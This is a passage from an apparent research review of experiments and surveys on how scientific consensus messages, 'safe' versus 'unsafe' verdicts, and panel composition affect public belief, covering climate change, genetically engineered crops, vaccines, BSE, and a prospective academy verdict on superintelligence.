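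Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested the gateway belief model on 1,104 Americans in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* and reported that the results supported it. Kahan reanalyzed their data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) and objected that people who had seen the message about scientific consensus did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

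The two sides disagreed about the same data because they analyzed it differently. The 2015 paper had traced a chain in which the message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, and people whose estimates rose also tended to change their beliefs. The researchers assigned the message at random, so it must have caused the rise in estimates. The later links are less certain because some people may be readier than others to revise their answers, and they would raise both their estimate and their belief even if neither change caused the other. Kahan avoided this problem by comparing everyone who saw the message with everyone who didn't.

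In their reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach maintained that the message had directly changed two of the four attitudes they measured. They attributed the other two results to unequal group sizes, since 989 people had seen a message and only 115 had not. This was a fair defense, because a study with so small a control group would often fail to detect an effect below about a quarter of a standard deviation.

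Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) answered the statistical part of Kahan's objection with a larger experiment, reported in *The Gateway Belief Model*. They recruited 6,301 Americans to match the population on age, education, political ideology and other traits. Half read that "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening", and half did a word-sorting task. Everyone answered the same climate questions before and after. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers also asked about drunk driving laws, the Apple Watch and a new Star Wars movie.

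People who saw the 97% message raised their estimate of scientific agreement by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the control group. Some were probably just repeating the number they had read minutes earlier. But the average estimate rose from about 67% to about 84%, still well short of 97%, so many people must have given an opinion of their own.

Personal opinions changed much less. On seven-point scales, belief that humans cause global warming rose by 0.20 more among people who saw the message than in the control group, and support for action rose by 0.08 more. Both differences were statistically significant, so the message did have an effect. Kahan had also doubted that the effect on support was large enough to matter in practice, and the new results favor him on this point, since 0.08 is only about 1% of the scale's range.

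### The test in 27 countries

Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran an experiment with 10,527 people across six continents. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and a third read neither figure. Adding the 88% figure did not change people's worry, support for action or belief that climate change is a crisis, perhaps because participants had already guessed that about 84% of experts thought so.

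The table compares this test with the American experiment of 2019. Each figure is the average effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations. The effects in the first column look larger partly because van der Linden and colleagues measured them against how much people's answers varied from the first survey to the second. The middle column shows them relative to how much people's opinions varied from one another, which is closer to what Većkalov and colleagues did.

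| Outcome | US, as published | US, against the spread of opinion | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is warming or changing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Compared this way, the two experiments have similar results in every row except the first. Participants in the 27 countries had less room to raise their estimates of scientific agreement because they started at 85%. The researchers had recruited them through social media, and 68% had a university degree.

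An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of public opinion past about four people in every hundred. That effect is real but small, and the effect on support for action was so weak that Većkalov and colleagues found slight evidence that there was none. They also summarize two meta-analyses, which pool many experiments. Consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.56 standard deviations and changed their own beliefs and worry by about 0.1. One of the meta-analyses, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action.

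Surveys had suggested that perceived agreement among scientists would matter more. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hornsey and others in which people's estimates of the scientific consensus predicted their belief in climate change better than ideology did. The experiments suggest that much of this link has causes other than perceived consensus changing beliefs. People who accept that humans are warming the planet may assume that scientists agree with them, and people who trust scientists may accept both the warming and the consensus.

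### NASEM's verdict on genetically modified food

Academy reports rarely state what percentage of experts agree, as in the claim that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. In 2016, for example, a NASEM committee reviewing genetically engineered crops reported finding no substantiated evidence that those on the market posed different risks to human health than conventional crops. Newspapers reported this as a finding that the crops were safe.

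A team connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center then tested whether hearing about that verdict changed people's minds, in an experiment published in 2019. They recruited 485 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave each person one of five short texts:

- a summary of NASEM's finding;
- a summary of a letter in which more than 100 Nobel laureates defended the crops;
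- a statement from a network of European scientists that there was no consensus on safety;
- a summary of an article accusing NASEM's committee of undisclosed conflicts of interest, which NASEM disputed;
- a brief history of baseball, for comparison.

Of the people who read the academies' message, 95% understood it to mean that the crops were safe, compared with 83% of those who read the laureates' letter. People also thought NASEM's position was more likely than either opposing position to represent the scientific community as a whole, by about half a point on a six-point scale.

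No other measure changed. People who had read NASEM's verdict were about as worried about genetically modified food as people who had read about baseball instead. The opposing messages had no significant effect on worry either. The researchers conclude that the two consensus messages had stronger arguments, but their comparisons showed no significant difference in argument strength between any two messages. The difference closest to significance was between the accusation against NASEM's committee and the laureates' letter, with the accusation scoring slightly higher.

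People's existing views mattered far more. To measure these views without revealing the topic, the researchers had asked how often people bought food labeled as free of genetically modified ingredients, hiding the question among nine others about shopping. People who bought such food more often were more worried afterward, whatever they had read. They also found the two consensus messages less convincing, but shopping habits made little difference to how people rated the opposing arguments. The researchers interpreted this as motivated reasoning, although the same pattern could arise if these shoppers already had reasons to doubt the scientists.

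The experiment rules out a large effect of NASEM's verdict on worry, but it had too few participants to rule out a small one. With about 100 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1, like those in the climate experiments, would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

People's estimates of scientific agreement are the one thing that consensus messages usually change a great deal. The baseball group guessed that about 60% of the relevant scientists thought the crops were as safe as others, and none of the four messages made a significant difference. This result is harder to explain away, because an effect as large as the one in the 27 countries would probably have shown up even in groups of this size. The researchers suggest that the messages failed because they contained no percentage. Without a figure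 such as 97%, readers who learn that a committee reached a conclusion must still guess how many other scientists share it.

This is a problem for an academy that wants to declare a consensus on superintelligence, because people may understand its verdict and regard it as the mainstream view without concluding that scientists broadly agree. Publishing a survey of the relevant experts alongside the report might help, but only if the experts did agree.

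### Do conservatives move less, or more?

Consensus messages have rarely driven people further apart, although Kahan's 2011 experiment led some researchers to expect that conservatives would reject the scientists more firmly once they heard how many of them agreed. The main exception is Cook and Lewandowsky's American sample, and even there only a few strong conservatives moved away from the scientists' position.

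In the 2019 experiment, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did. They had more to correct because they started at 62%, compared with 76% for liberals. But their own beliefs about global warming, their worry and their support for action did not change reliably more than liberals' did. The message therefore brought the two sides' estimates of scientific agreement closer together but left their own views on climate change about as far apart as before.

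Većkalov and colleagues found something similar. People on the right, and people with little trust in climate scientists, raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, again apparently because they started lower and had more to learn. But when a left-leaning and a right-leaning person had both guessed 75%, the left-leaning one was likely to move further, so conservatives resist the message somewhat more than liberals do.

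Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to change their minds about what scientists believe than about what is true, because the first kind of change doesn't threaten their identity. A conservative rancher can accept that nearly all climate scientists blame humans for global warming and still think they are wrong. This distinction helps reconcile the later experiments with Kahan's. The rancher might refuse to call one alarmed scientist an expert, yet correctly tell a pollster what most climate scientists think.

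A consensus message can also change people's opinion of the scientists. Orchinik and colleagues tested this in *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. People who hear that scientists agree might conclude that the scientists are skilled and have found the truth, or that they are conspiring. On the whole, the message improved participants' opinion of climate scientists, especially of their skill. This improvement accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change.

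### Whether the effects last

In most of these experiments, people answered questions within minutes of reading the message and saw no arguments against it. An academy's verdict would have to stay persuasive for months while critics disputed it.

Većkalov and colleagues cite studies in which people's estimates of scientific agreement were still higher days and even weeks after a consensus message. The message affects these estimates most, however. A change of 0.1 standard deviations in people's own beliefs would need to fade only a little before researchers could no longer detect it.

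The evidence on counter-messages is mixed. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus message persuades less when someone contests it, and that misinformation or news coverage that gives both sides equal weight can easily cancel its effect on perceived agreement. Većkalov and colleagues cite other work in which consensus messages weakened the effect of opposing arguments, and in which repeating the message helped people who had heard contradictory claims in between. They also report that even a little visible disagreement among environmental scientists can weaken the message. The order of the messages and the amount of each probably both matter, so an academy that published its verdict only once would be in a weak position.

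Opponents of climate policy saw the value of visible scientific disagreement long before psychologists tested its effects. Van der Linden and colleagues quote a 2002 memo by the political strategist Frank Luntz, who advised his clients to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, van der Linden more recently proposed a reverse version of the gateway model, in which misinformation lowers people's estimates of scientific agreement and thereby their belief in climate change.

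A campaigner has to make scientists who mostly agree about climate change look divided. He wouldn't need to do this for superintelligence, because well-known researchers already disagree about it in public.

### Experiments about AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on telling people how much experts agree about the risks of advanced AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) is the closest, but it concerns AI's benefits. In its two preregistered experiments, consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement. Higher estimates were associated with more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research. These effects on support were indirect, like those in the gateway belief model's original test, so there is the same doubt about whether each change caused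 the next.

Those experiments suggest that a consensus message can work on a subject where the parties haven't yet taken opposing sides. They are better evidence about a "safe" verdict than an "unsafe" one, because their messages were favorable to AI.

A few other studies tested messages about AI's dangers or side effects, but not expert agreement:

- Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried out messages about AI's risks on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme, which is bad news for a panel whose subject would be exactly that.
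- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. It made very little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.
- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who chose to attend an event about AI risk at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% came away rating the risk higher and nobody rated it lower. The few who called themselves experts moved only downward, if at all.

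The Harvard result is much larger than any in the climate experiments, but it is weak evidence about the general public. The study had no control group, and people who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are probably easier to persuade than most. The attendees also heard whole arguments in person, which is far more than most citizens would get from an academy's report.

Consensus messages about climate change work by correcting a mistake, because most people underestimate how many scientists agree. An academy can't yet do the same for superintelligence, because people who think experts are divided over it are right.

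It is also unclear how much agreement among scientists people would want. In the experiment on genetically modified food, participants said on average that a consensus requires 62% of scientists to agree, but their answers varied widely. They agreed only slightly that people should update their views to match a scientific consensus, averaging 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 6.

### What one verdict could achieve

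The 97% message raised belief that humans cause climate change by 0.10 standard deviations. If half of Americans already believed what an academy was about to announce, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 54% if everyone heard the announcement, or about 52% if only half did. Support for a policy based on the academy's conclusion would rise by less, perhaps one or two points among those who heard it and about half that in the country as a whole.

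If Democrats and Republicans both moved by this amount, the academy would have persuaded some people in each party, but the partisan gap would stay almost unchanged.

A verdict on superintelligence might have a larger effect than the messages in these experiments. Većkalov and colleagues found that consensus messages changed estimates of scientific agreement most among people who hadn't heard them before, and almost nobody has heard an academy rule on superintelligence. News coverage would also repeat the verdict for weeks, while a participant in an experiment reads one sentence once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that after NASEM's 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, public sentiment shifted most among the people who trusted science least, even though reading a summary of the same report did not measurably change anyone's worry in the experiment.

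But participants in experiments have to look at the message, and nobody tells them that the committee is corrupt. The academy would probably also have no figure like the 97% agreement among climate scientists to report. A reasonable guess is therefore that a single verdict would raise belief in its conclusion by two to four points and change support for policy less. That could decide a close vote on whether to lift a ban, but if 40% of the public accepted the academy's conclusion beforehand, most people would still reject it or be unsure afterward.

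## Why "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are received differently

People may believe a committee when it calls something dangerous but doubt the same committee when it calls something safe. Psychologists have studied two often conflicting tendencies that could cause such a difference. People tend to believe bad news about a risk more readily than good news, but they also tend to doubt a danger when they dislike its remedy.

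### Bad news and good news about risks

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which is known as the asymmetry hypothesis. He and his colleagues had shown people 45 good and bad statements about the running of a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust in the managers. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed the answers, which ran from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.7 points, while good news raised it by 3.1. Falsified records and drunk employees lowered trust the most, and a local board with the power to close the plant raised it the most.

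*Better Negative than Positive* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports three studies in which people trusted research more when it found a health risk than when it found little or none. In one study, people had more confidence in animal tests that showed a food additive to be harmful than in tests that showed it to be harmless. The effect didn't depend on how credible the source was, so people might doubt "safe" verdicts more than "unsafe" ones even when they come from an academy they consider credible.

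Some of this doubt is reasonable. Anyone who suspects an academy of leaning toward "safe" should give more weight to an "unsafe" verdict. Wrongly eating a food coloring might also make a shopper ill, which is worse than missing out on brighter candy by wrongly avoiding it. That difference is a reason to be cautious, but it isn't evidence that the coloring is dangerous.

### How much prior attitudes explain

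The early studies were about nuclear power and food additives, which many people already disliked. Perhaps people favored bad news only because it fitted what they already thought.

*Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments on how people respond to warnings and reassurances. In the first, 235 people read messages about a food additive. Overall, they trusted the warnings more, but only those who already disliked the additive distrusted the reassurances. In the second, 252 people read messages about a vitamin, which most people like, and the reassurances changed their sense of the risk more than the warnings did.

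Eiser and White describe a similar reversal for trust. When researchers attributed the same 12 events to either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry, bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, while the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry. The result might be different in the United States today, given how few Republicans now think well of the pharmaceutical industry.

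Existing trust also tends to persist despite new information. In two surveys reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002), people who distrusted an industry continued to trust it less than others did, whether the news was good or bad. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 allowed a better test, with a real disaster. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people living near a British nuclear plant shortly before the accident, and they questioned the same people again afterward. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

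Trust may even follow from attitudes, rather than the other way around. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) found that people's attitudes to genetically modified food seemed to determine how far they trusted the sources of information about it. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of this research, Siegrist (2021) cautions that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect.

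Some asymmetry remains, however. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against the food interpreted events to suit those views, but people in the middle still gave more weight to bad news. Most people presumably have no firm view on superintelligence, so if the same pattern holds there, much of the public would find a "safe" verdict harder to believe than an "unsafe" one.

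### Which mistakes people forgive

An academy can err by calling something harmless dangerous, which is a false alarm, or by calling something dangerous safe, which is a miss. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which about 60 people read about nuclear plant managers who had made one of these mistakes or judged correctly, and who had either told the public or kept quiet.

In the false-alarm example, managers shut down a plant and warned residents because of a faulty warning system. Trust rose when they admitted the mistake, and by more than it did after a correct alarm. Trust collapsed only when managers missed a real danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted missing one. The results were similar for vaccines, computer viruses and prescription drugs.

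A committee that cared only about its reputation would therefore have a reason to say "unsafe". The incentive would be even stronger for superintelligence, because an "unsafe" verdict might never be tested. A shrewd listener might give such a verdict less weight. People might also be less forgiving of a false alarm that did more harm. The residents in the experiment lost very little when the plant shut down, whereas a mistaken ban could delay new medicines for years. Eiser and White also point out that they tested only single mistakes and that people might not tolerate several false alarms in a row.

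### Doubting a danger because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the usual solution. In one of their four studies, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology.

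According to *How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate* (2014), 22% of Republicans who read about regulation as a remedy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as a statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The choice of remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs. Troy Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

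Liberals did the same thing with gun laws. Supporters of gun control played down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was to make guns easier to own.

The 33-point difference among Republicans is suspiciously large, since telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree moves belief by only a few points. Republicans may also have inferred from the carbon tax that the statement came from Democrats, whom they already had reasons to distrust, so motivated reasoning isn't the only possible explanation. Still, the experiment shows that what people believe about a danger can depend on which policy appears beside it.

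An academy can sometimes avoid this problem by reporting on a risk without recommending a remedy. That would hardly work for superintelligence, because the *Statement on Superintelligence* fixes the remedy in advance, and everyone would know that an "unsafe" verdict would keep the ban in place. Solution aversion could also make people doubt a "safe" verdict. A truck driver who supports the ban because it protects his job would lose that protection if an academy declared superintelligence safe, so he would have a motive to find fault with the committee.

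The two tendencies make different predictions about the academies' past verdicts:

| Verdict | Who should doubt it, if bad news is easier to believe | Who should doubt it, if people dislike the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered crops are as safe to eat as others | Undecided people in both parties, and people who already dislike the crops | People who want labels or limits on the crops |
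| Vaccines don't cause autism | Undecided parents, and people who already distrust vaccines | Opponents of vaccine mandates |
| Humans are warming the planet | Few people | Opponents of regulation, most of them Republicans |

### Genetically engineered crops

ITIF's *U.S. National Academy of Science Reaffirms Safety of GMOs for 11th Time* (2016) counts ten reviews by the academies, starting in 1987, before NASEM's May 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. Those reviews don't seem to have convinced many people. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016) reports that before the 2016 review, 57% of Americans thought genetically modified foods were generally unsafe to eat and 37% thought they were safe, while 88% of scientists called them safe.

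The public disagreed with scientists more about the reassuring finding that genetically modified food is safe than about some alarming findings. AgWeb's *Scientists and Consumers Clash over GMO, Climate Change Beliefs* lists the gaps that the Pew Research Center found between the two groups: 51 points on whether genetically modified food is safe, 40 on whether food grown with pesticides is safe, 37 on whether humans are the main cause of climate change, and 23 on whether population growth will be a major problem. This pattern fits the asymmetry hypothesis, but four topics are too few to prove it, and the same surveys found a gap of only 18 points on whether to require childhood vaccines.

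The study *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine report on genetically engineered crops* compares a telephone survey of 1,025 adults, which ended two days before the report's 2016 release, with one of 1,008 adults over the five days after it. After adjusting for age, education, ideology and other traits, the researchers found that the second group saw less risk to society from the crops than the first, but no more benefit. Twitter posts about the crops also became less negative, but only for about a week.

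The report lowered perceived risk mainly among people who doubted that university scientists were credible or that scientific studies were reliable, although the researchers had expected it to reassure people who trusted scientists. Those who trusted scientists may have changed less because they already saw little risk. The result counts against the idea that distrustful people always resist good news. Respondents to the same surveys also rated how much they would trust a report from the National Academy of Sciences to be unbiased, and the average was 2.5, the midpoint of the 1-to-4 scale.

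But only 18% of adults had heard of the report in the days after its release, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans support GMO food labels but don't know much about safety*. If the report influenced only those people, it would have had to change their average answer by more than five points to move the national average by one point (1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6). A change that large is possible, but experiments usually find smaller ones, and reading a summary of the same report had no measurable effect on worry in the experiment described earlier.

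Any improvement was temporary, as the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who thought genetically modified foods were worse for people's health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Despite the NASEM report, Pew also found that a majority of Americans in 2016 still thought scientists disagreed about whether the foods were safe. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against the crops, used similar Pew results to dispute that there was a consensus, noting that the NASEM report had only 20 authors.

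The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 88% of respondents in the survey that began on the day of the release supported mandatory labels on genetically modified food. This support was also hard to reconcile with the verdict, although many of them may have just wanted to know what they were eating, which is compatible with believing the academies.

### Vaccines and autism

In 2004 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine and part of NASEM, examined whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or thimerosal, a vaccine preservative containing mercury, caused autism. It concluded that the evidence favored rejecting both ideas. Three years earlier, it had called the thimerosal theory plausible but unproven.

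There seems to be no good poll from before 2004 to compare with later ones. Gallup found in 2015 that 6% of Americans thought vaccines caused autism, 41% thought they didn't, and 52% were unsure. In 2024 the figures were 13%, 36% and 51%. So twenty years after the 2004 verdict, few people rejected it, but only about a third accepted it. The asymmetry hypothesis predicts roughly this for undecided people, because a frightening story can unsettle them more easily than a reassuring report can calm them.

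Solution aversion may explain why the parties then moved apart. Between 2019 and 2024, Gallup found that the share of Republicans who called it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 52% to 26%, while the share of Democrats fell only from 67% to 63%. The evidence on autism hadn't changed in those five years, but the government had mandated a different vaccine, and many Republicans resented the mandate. Republicans also heard a lot of criticism of vaccines from their own politicians and media, so the mandates can't explain the whole drop.

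The federal government has since moved away from the 2004 verdict. In July 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, endorsed a recommendation against flu vaccines containing thimerosal. That November the CDC's website stopped ruling out a link between infant vaccines and autism. The Institute of Medicine's committee had examined only MMR and thimerosal in 2004, not every infant vaccine, so the new wording did not entirely contradict its verdict. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommended for all children.

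After these reversals replaced reassurances about vaccines with warnings, Democrats' trust in the CDC fell, and far more people sided with the pediatricians than with the agency over the hepatitis B vaccine. By that time, an official warning seemed to reduce trust in the CDC more than trust in the vaccine. A general tendency to believe bad news more readily would not explain this reaction. Most of these people presumably already thought well of vaccines, so their reaction fits the research on prior attitudes.

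### Climate change

The academies have warned about global warming since 1979, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated how much warming carbon dioxide could cause. In later reports, they attributed the warming to humans more firmly. But in March 2026, only 48% of Americans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, according to the Pew report *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026). The table shows the percentage who gave that answer.

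| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 45 | 49 | 47 | 52 | 53 | 46 | 48 |
| Democrats | 66 | 70 | 69 | 77 | 77 | 73 | 75 |
| Republicans | 20 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 19 | 21 |
| Partisan gap (points) | 46 | 48 | 48 | 54 | 53 | 54 | 54 |

NASEM published another major report on climate change in September 2025, and politicians fought over it. The figure was two points higher in March 2026 than in 2023, both among all adults and within each party. *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (Branch, 2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for 2026, and the 2023 survey had its own, so the change could easily be chance.

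The asymmetry hypothesis predicts that people will readily believe bad news from scientists, yet fewer than half accept that humans are warming the planet. Solution aversion explains this pattern much better. Most Republicans accept that the planet is warming, with 21% blaming humans and 37% blaming natural patterns, while 23% see no solid evidence. But most reject the human cause, which is the part of the verdict that implies limits on coal, oil and gas.

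But solution aversion doesn't explain everything. If Republicans doubted the human cause only because they feared regulation, their doubts should have eased when the Trump administration loosened limits on power plants and left international climate agreements, but they hardly did. Kennedy and Pula also report that 54% of Republicans support taking part in international efforts on climate change. Since 21% accept that humans are the main cause of warming, at least 33% must support such efforts without accepting this. After decades of argument, many people's answers may depend more on party loyalty than on any particular remedy.

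### What comparing opinion before and after can't show

None of these cases isolates the effect of the academies' reports. An academy publishes its report to the whole country at once, so unlike in an experiment, there is no comparison group to show what people would have thought without it. If opinion stayed stable, the report may have had no effect or may have prevented a decline.

Researchers in 2016 compared surveys taken a few days apart, which left less time for other events to interfere. But Senator Sanders had been campaigning for labels on genetically modified food just before the report came out. The two surveys also questioned different people, and only 6% and 8% of those approached took part. An effect that appears within five days may also disappear within a month.

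Measuring opinion long after a report shows whether a change lasted, but makes it harder to separate the report's effect from that of other events. Between the 2004 verdict on vaccines and Gallup's 2024 poll, the journal that had published the most famous study linking MMR to autism retracted it, social media spread, and a pandemic made vaccination a partisan issue. Academies also tend to study subjects that are already disputed, so a report is likely to appear when opinion is changing for other reasons.

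### When "safe" proved wrong

Britain's experience with BSE, or mad cow disease, is an example of failed official reassurance about a risk. Vets identified the disease in cattle in 1986. In 1989 a small group of scientists, appointed by the government and led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

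Ministers repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new, fatal brain disease in ten young people. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

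A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government hadn't lied. Ministers had believed the risk was remote and had wanted to prevent a panic. The inquiry nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that the public felt betrayed and had lost confidence in government statements about risk. The nuclear plant experiment suggests that missing a danger and eventually admitting it should have reduced trust relatively little. But unlike the managers in that experiment, these officials had spent years telling the public not to worry.

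The damage to trust in scientists is harder to measure. The polling company MORI found in 1997 that 63% of British adults trusted scientists to tell the truth, but it had no earlier figure for comparison. The share was above 80% by the late 2010s, so any loss was temporary. In 2000 the government set up an independent Food Standards Agency, which took over the handling of food risks from the ministry responsible for promoting farming.

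The claim that MMR might cause autism appeared in 1998, only two years after the announcement about beef, so parents had had little time to regain their confidence. Ministers again assured the public that there was nothing to fear. They were right this time, but the share of young children in England who received the vaccine fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04. The scare itself could account for much of that fall, though memories of the beef campaign can't have helped.

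## How the make-up and manner of a panel affect belief

An academy can choose who sits on a panel, who presents the report, and how openly the report admits doubt and disagreement. A few of these choices seem to move opinion more than a consensus message does, but researchers have rarely tested them in studies with both a partisan audience and a real institution.

### A speaker from the listener's own party

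For *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) had people read an article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus. Some read only the article, while others also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

*Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an experiment that two researchers ran online with 970 people and then with 1,338. A correction from scientists moderately raised belief in the scientific consensus on climate change. But Republicans and independents responded most to a Republican politician, who was up to 15% more persuasive than the scientists on whether climate change is serious. Even Democrats responded more to a Republican politician than to a Democratic one.

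Benegal and Scruggs suspect that such statements persuade because they are rare and can be risky for the speaker. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. A panel member who votes Republican risks much less, so she might persuade fewer people. On superintelligence, it isn't yet clear which verdict would be politically risky for a Republican.

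Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021), however, reported that partisan and consensus messaging had limited effects in correcting misperceptions about science.

### A panel with both parties on it

People who don't know a panel's politics may guess them from its verdict. Votruba and Kwan (2015), in *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive*, asked 287 Americans to imagine a ten-member state legislature that had consulted experts and then voted to join an optional part of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. The vote was either 9–1 or 6–4. Half the participants learned that the legislature had five Democrats and five Republicans, and the rest learned nothing about its members. The table shows their average opinion of the optional part, on a scale from 1 to 7.

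| What people knew | After a 9–1 vote | After a 6–4 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the members' parties | 4.36 | 4.62 |
| Five Democrats and five Republicans | 5.12 | 4.41 |

Without information about parties, near-unanimity didn't help, apparently because people took it as a sign of one-party control. They guessed that the legislature that voted 9–1 had about seven Democrats. Knowing that the parties were balanced raised opinion after the 9–1 vote by nearly half a standard deviation, several times the effect of the 97% message on belief in human-caused climate change.

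Only about 35 of the participants were Republicans, so the result mostly shows that Democrats and independents like agreement between the parties. People also expect legislators to have a party, whereas an academy that announced its panelists' voting records might convince people that the panel was political. The academy would also struggle to find enough Republicans, since few scientists belong to the party.

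### Shared values

According to one theory of trust, people rely on those who seem to share their values on the matter at hand, as well as those who seem competent. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) found that this theory fitted Zürich students' views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well. But their study was a survey, so it can't show that shared values create trust. A student who likes nuclear power may assume that the people who run the plants share his values.

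In *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, Drummond, Gray and colleagues (2020) came closer to an academy's situation by asking about a real body, the EPA's Science Advisory Board. In 2017 the EPA had barred scientists with EPA grants from serving, which raised industry's share of the seats. The researchers told a nationally representative sample of 900 adults that the board was 80% industry scientists, 80% academics, or half of each. They expected conservatives to prefer industry scientists and liberals to prefer academics.

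They were right only about liberals. They estimated that replacing an industry majority with an academic one raised trust in the board to be unbiased by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale for someone of average ideology. The rise was 0.88 points for someone two steps more liberal and about zero for someone two steps more conservative (0.435 − 2 × 0.223). These estimates adjust for people's values, among other traits, and the differences were generally smaller without that adjustment. If an academy's panel worked the same way, removing industry scientists would raise liberals' trust, leave conservatives' trust unchanged and so widen the gap between them.

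Choosing scientists from other fields probably wouldn't avoid this problem. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, which covered 7,800 people, found that the link between ideology and trust varied by scientific occupation, but that liberals trusted most kinds of scientist more than conservatives did.

The make-up of a board may also matter less once people know what it decided. In a separate experiment, much the same team gave people scenarios based on the EPA board's actual deliberations, including its recommendations. *Industry‐Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (Árvai, Gray and colleagues, 2020) found that the mix of scientists no longer affected how legitimate the board seemed, although people still suspected industry scientists of protecting business. Stricter recommendations made any board seem more legitimate. People might therefore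 accept a panel that reaches an "unsafe" verdict, even if they would have distrusted it based on its make-up alone.

Scientists could instead state their values openly. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested this on 494 people with an invented scientist who had studied BPA, a chemical used in plastics. On a seven-point scale, people rated him 0.75 points lower if he said he put economic growth first, and 0.31 points lower if he said he put public health first, than if he mentioned no values. The penalty almost disappeared when his conclusion went against his stated values and suited the listener's priorities less well, as when a scientist who put health first told health-minded people that BPA was harmless. His conclusion had a larger effect than his values, as people rated him 1.05 points higher if he found that BPA caused harm.

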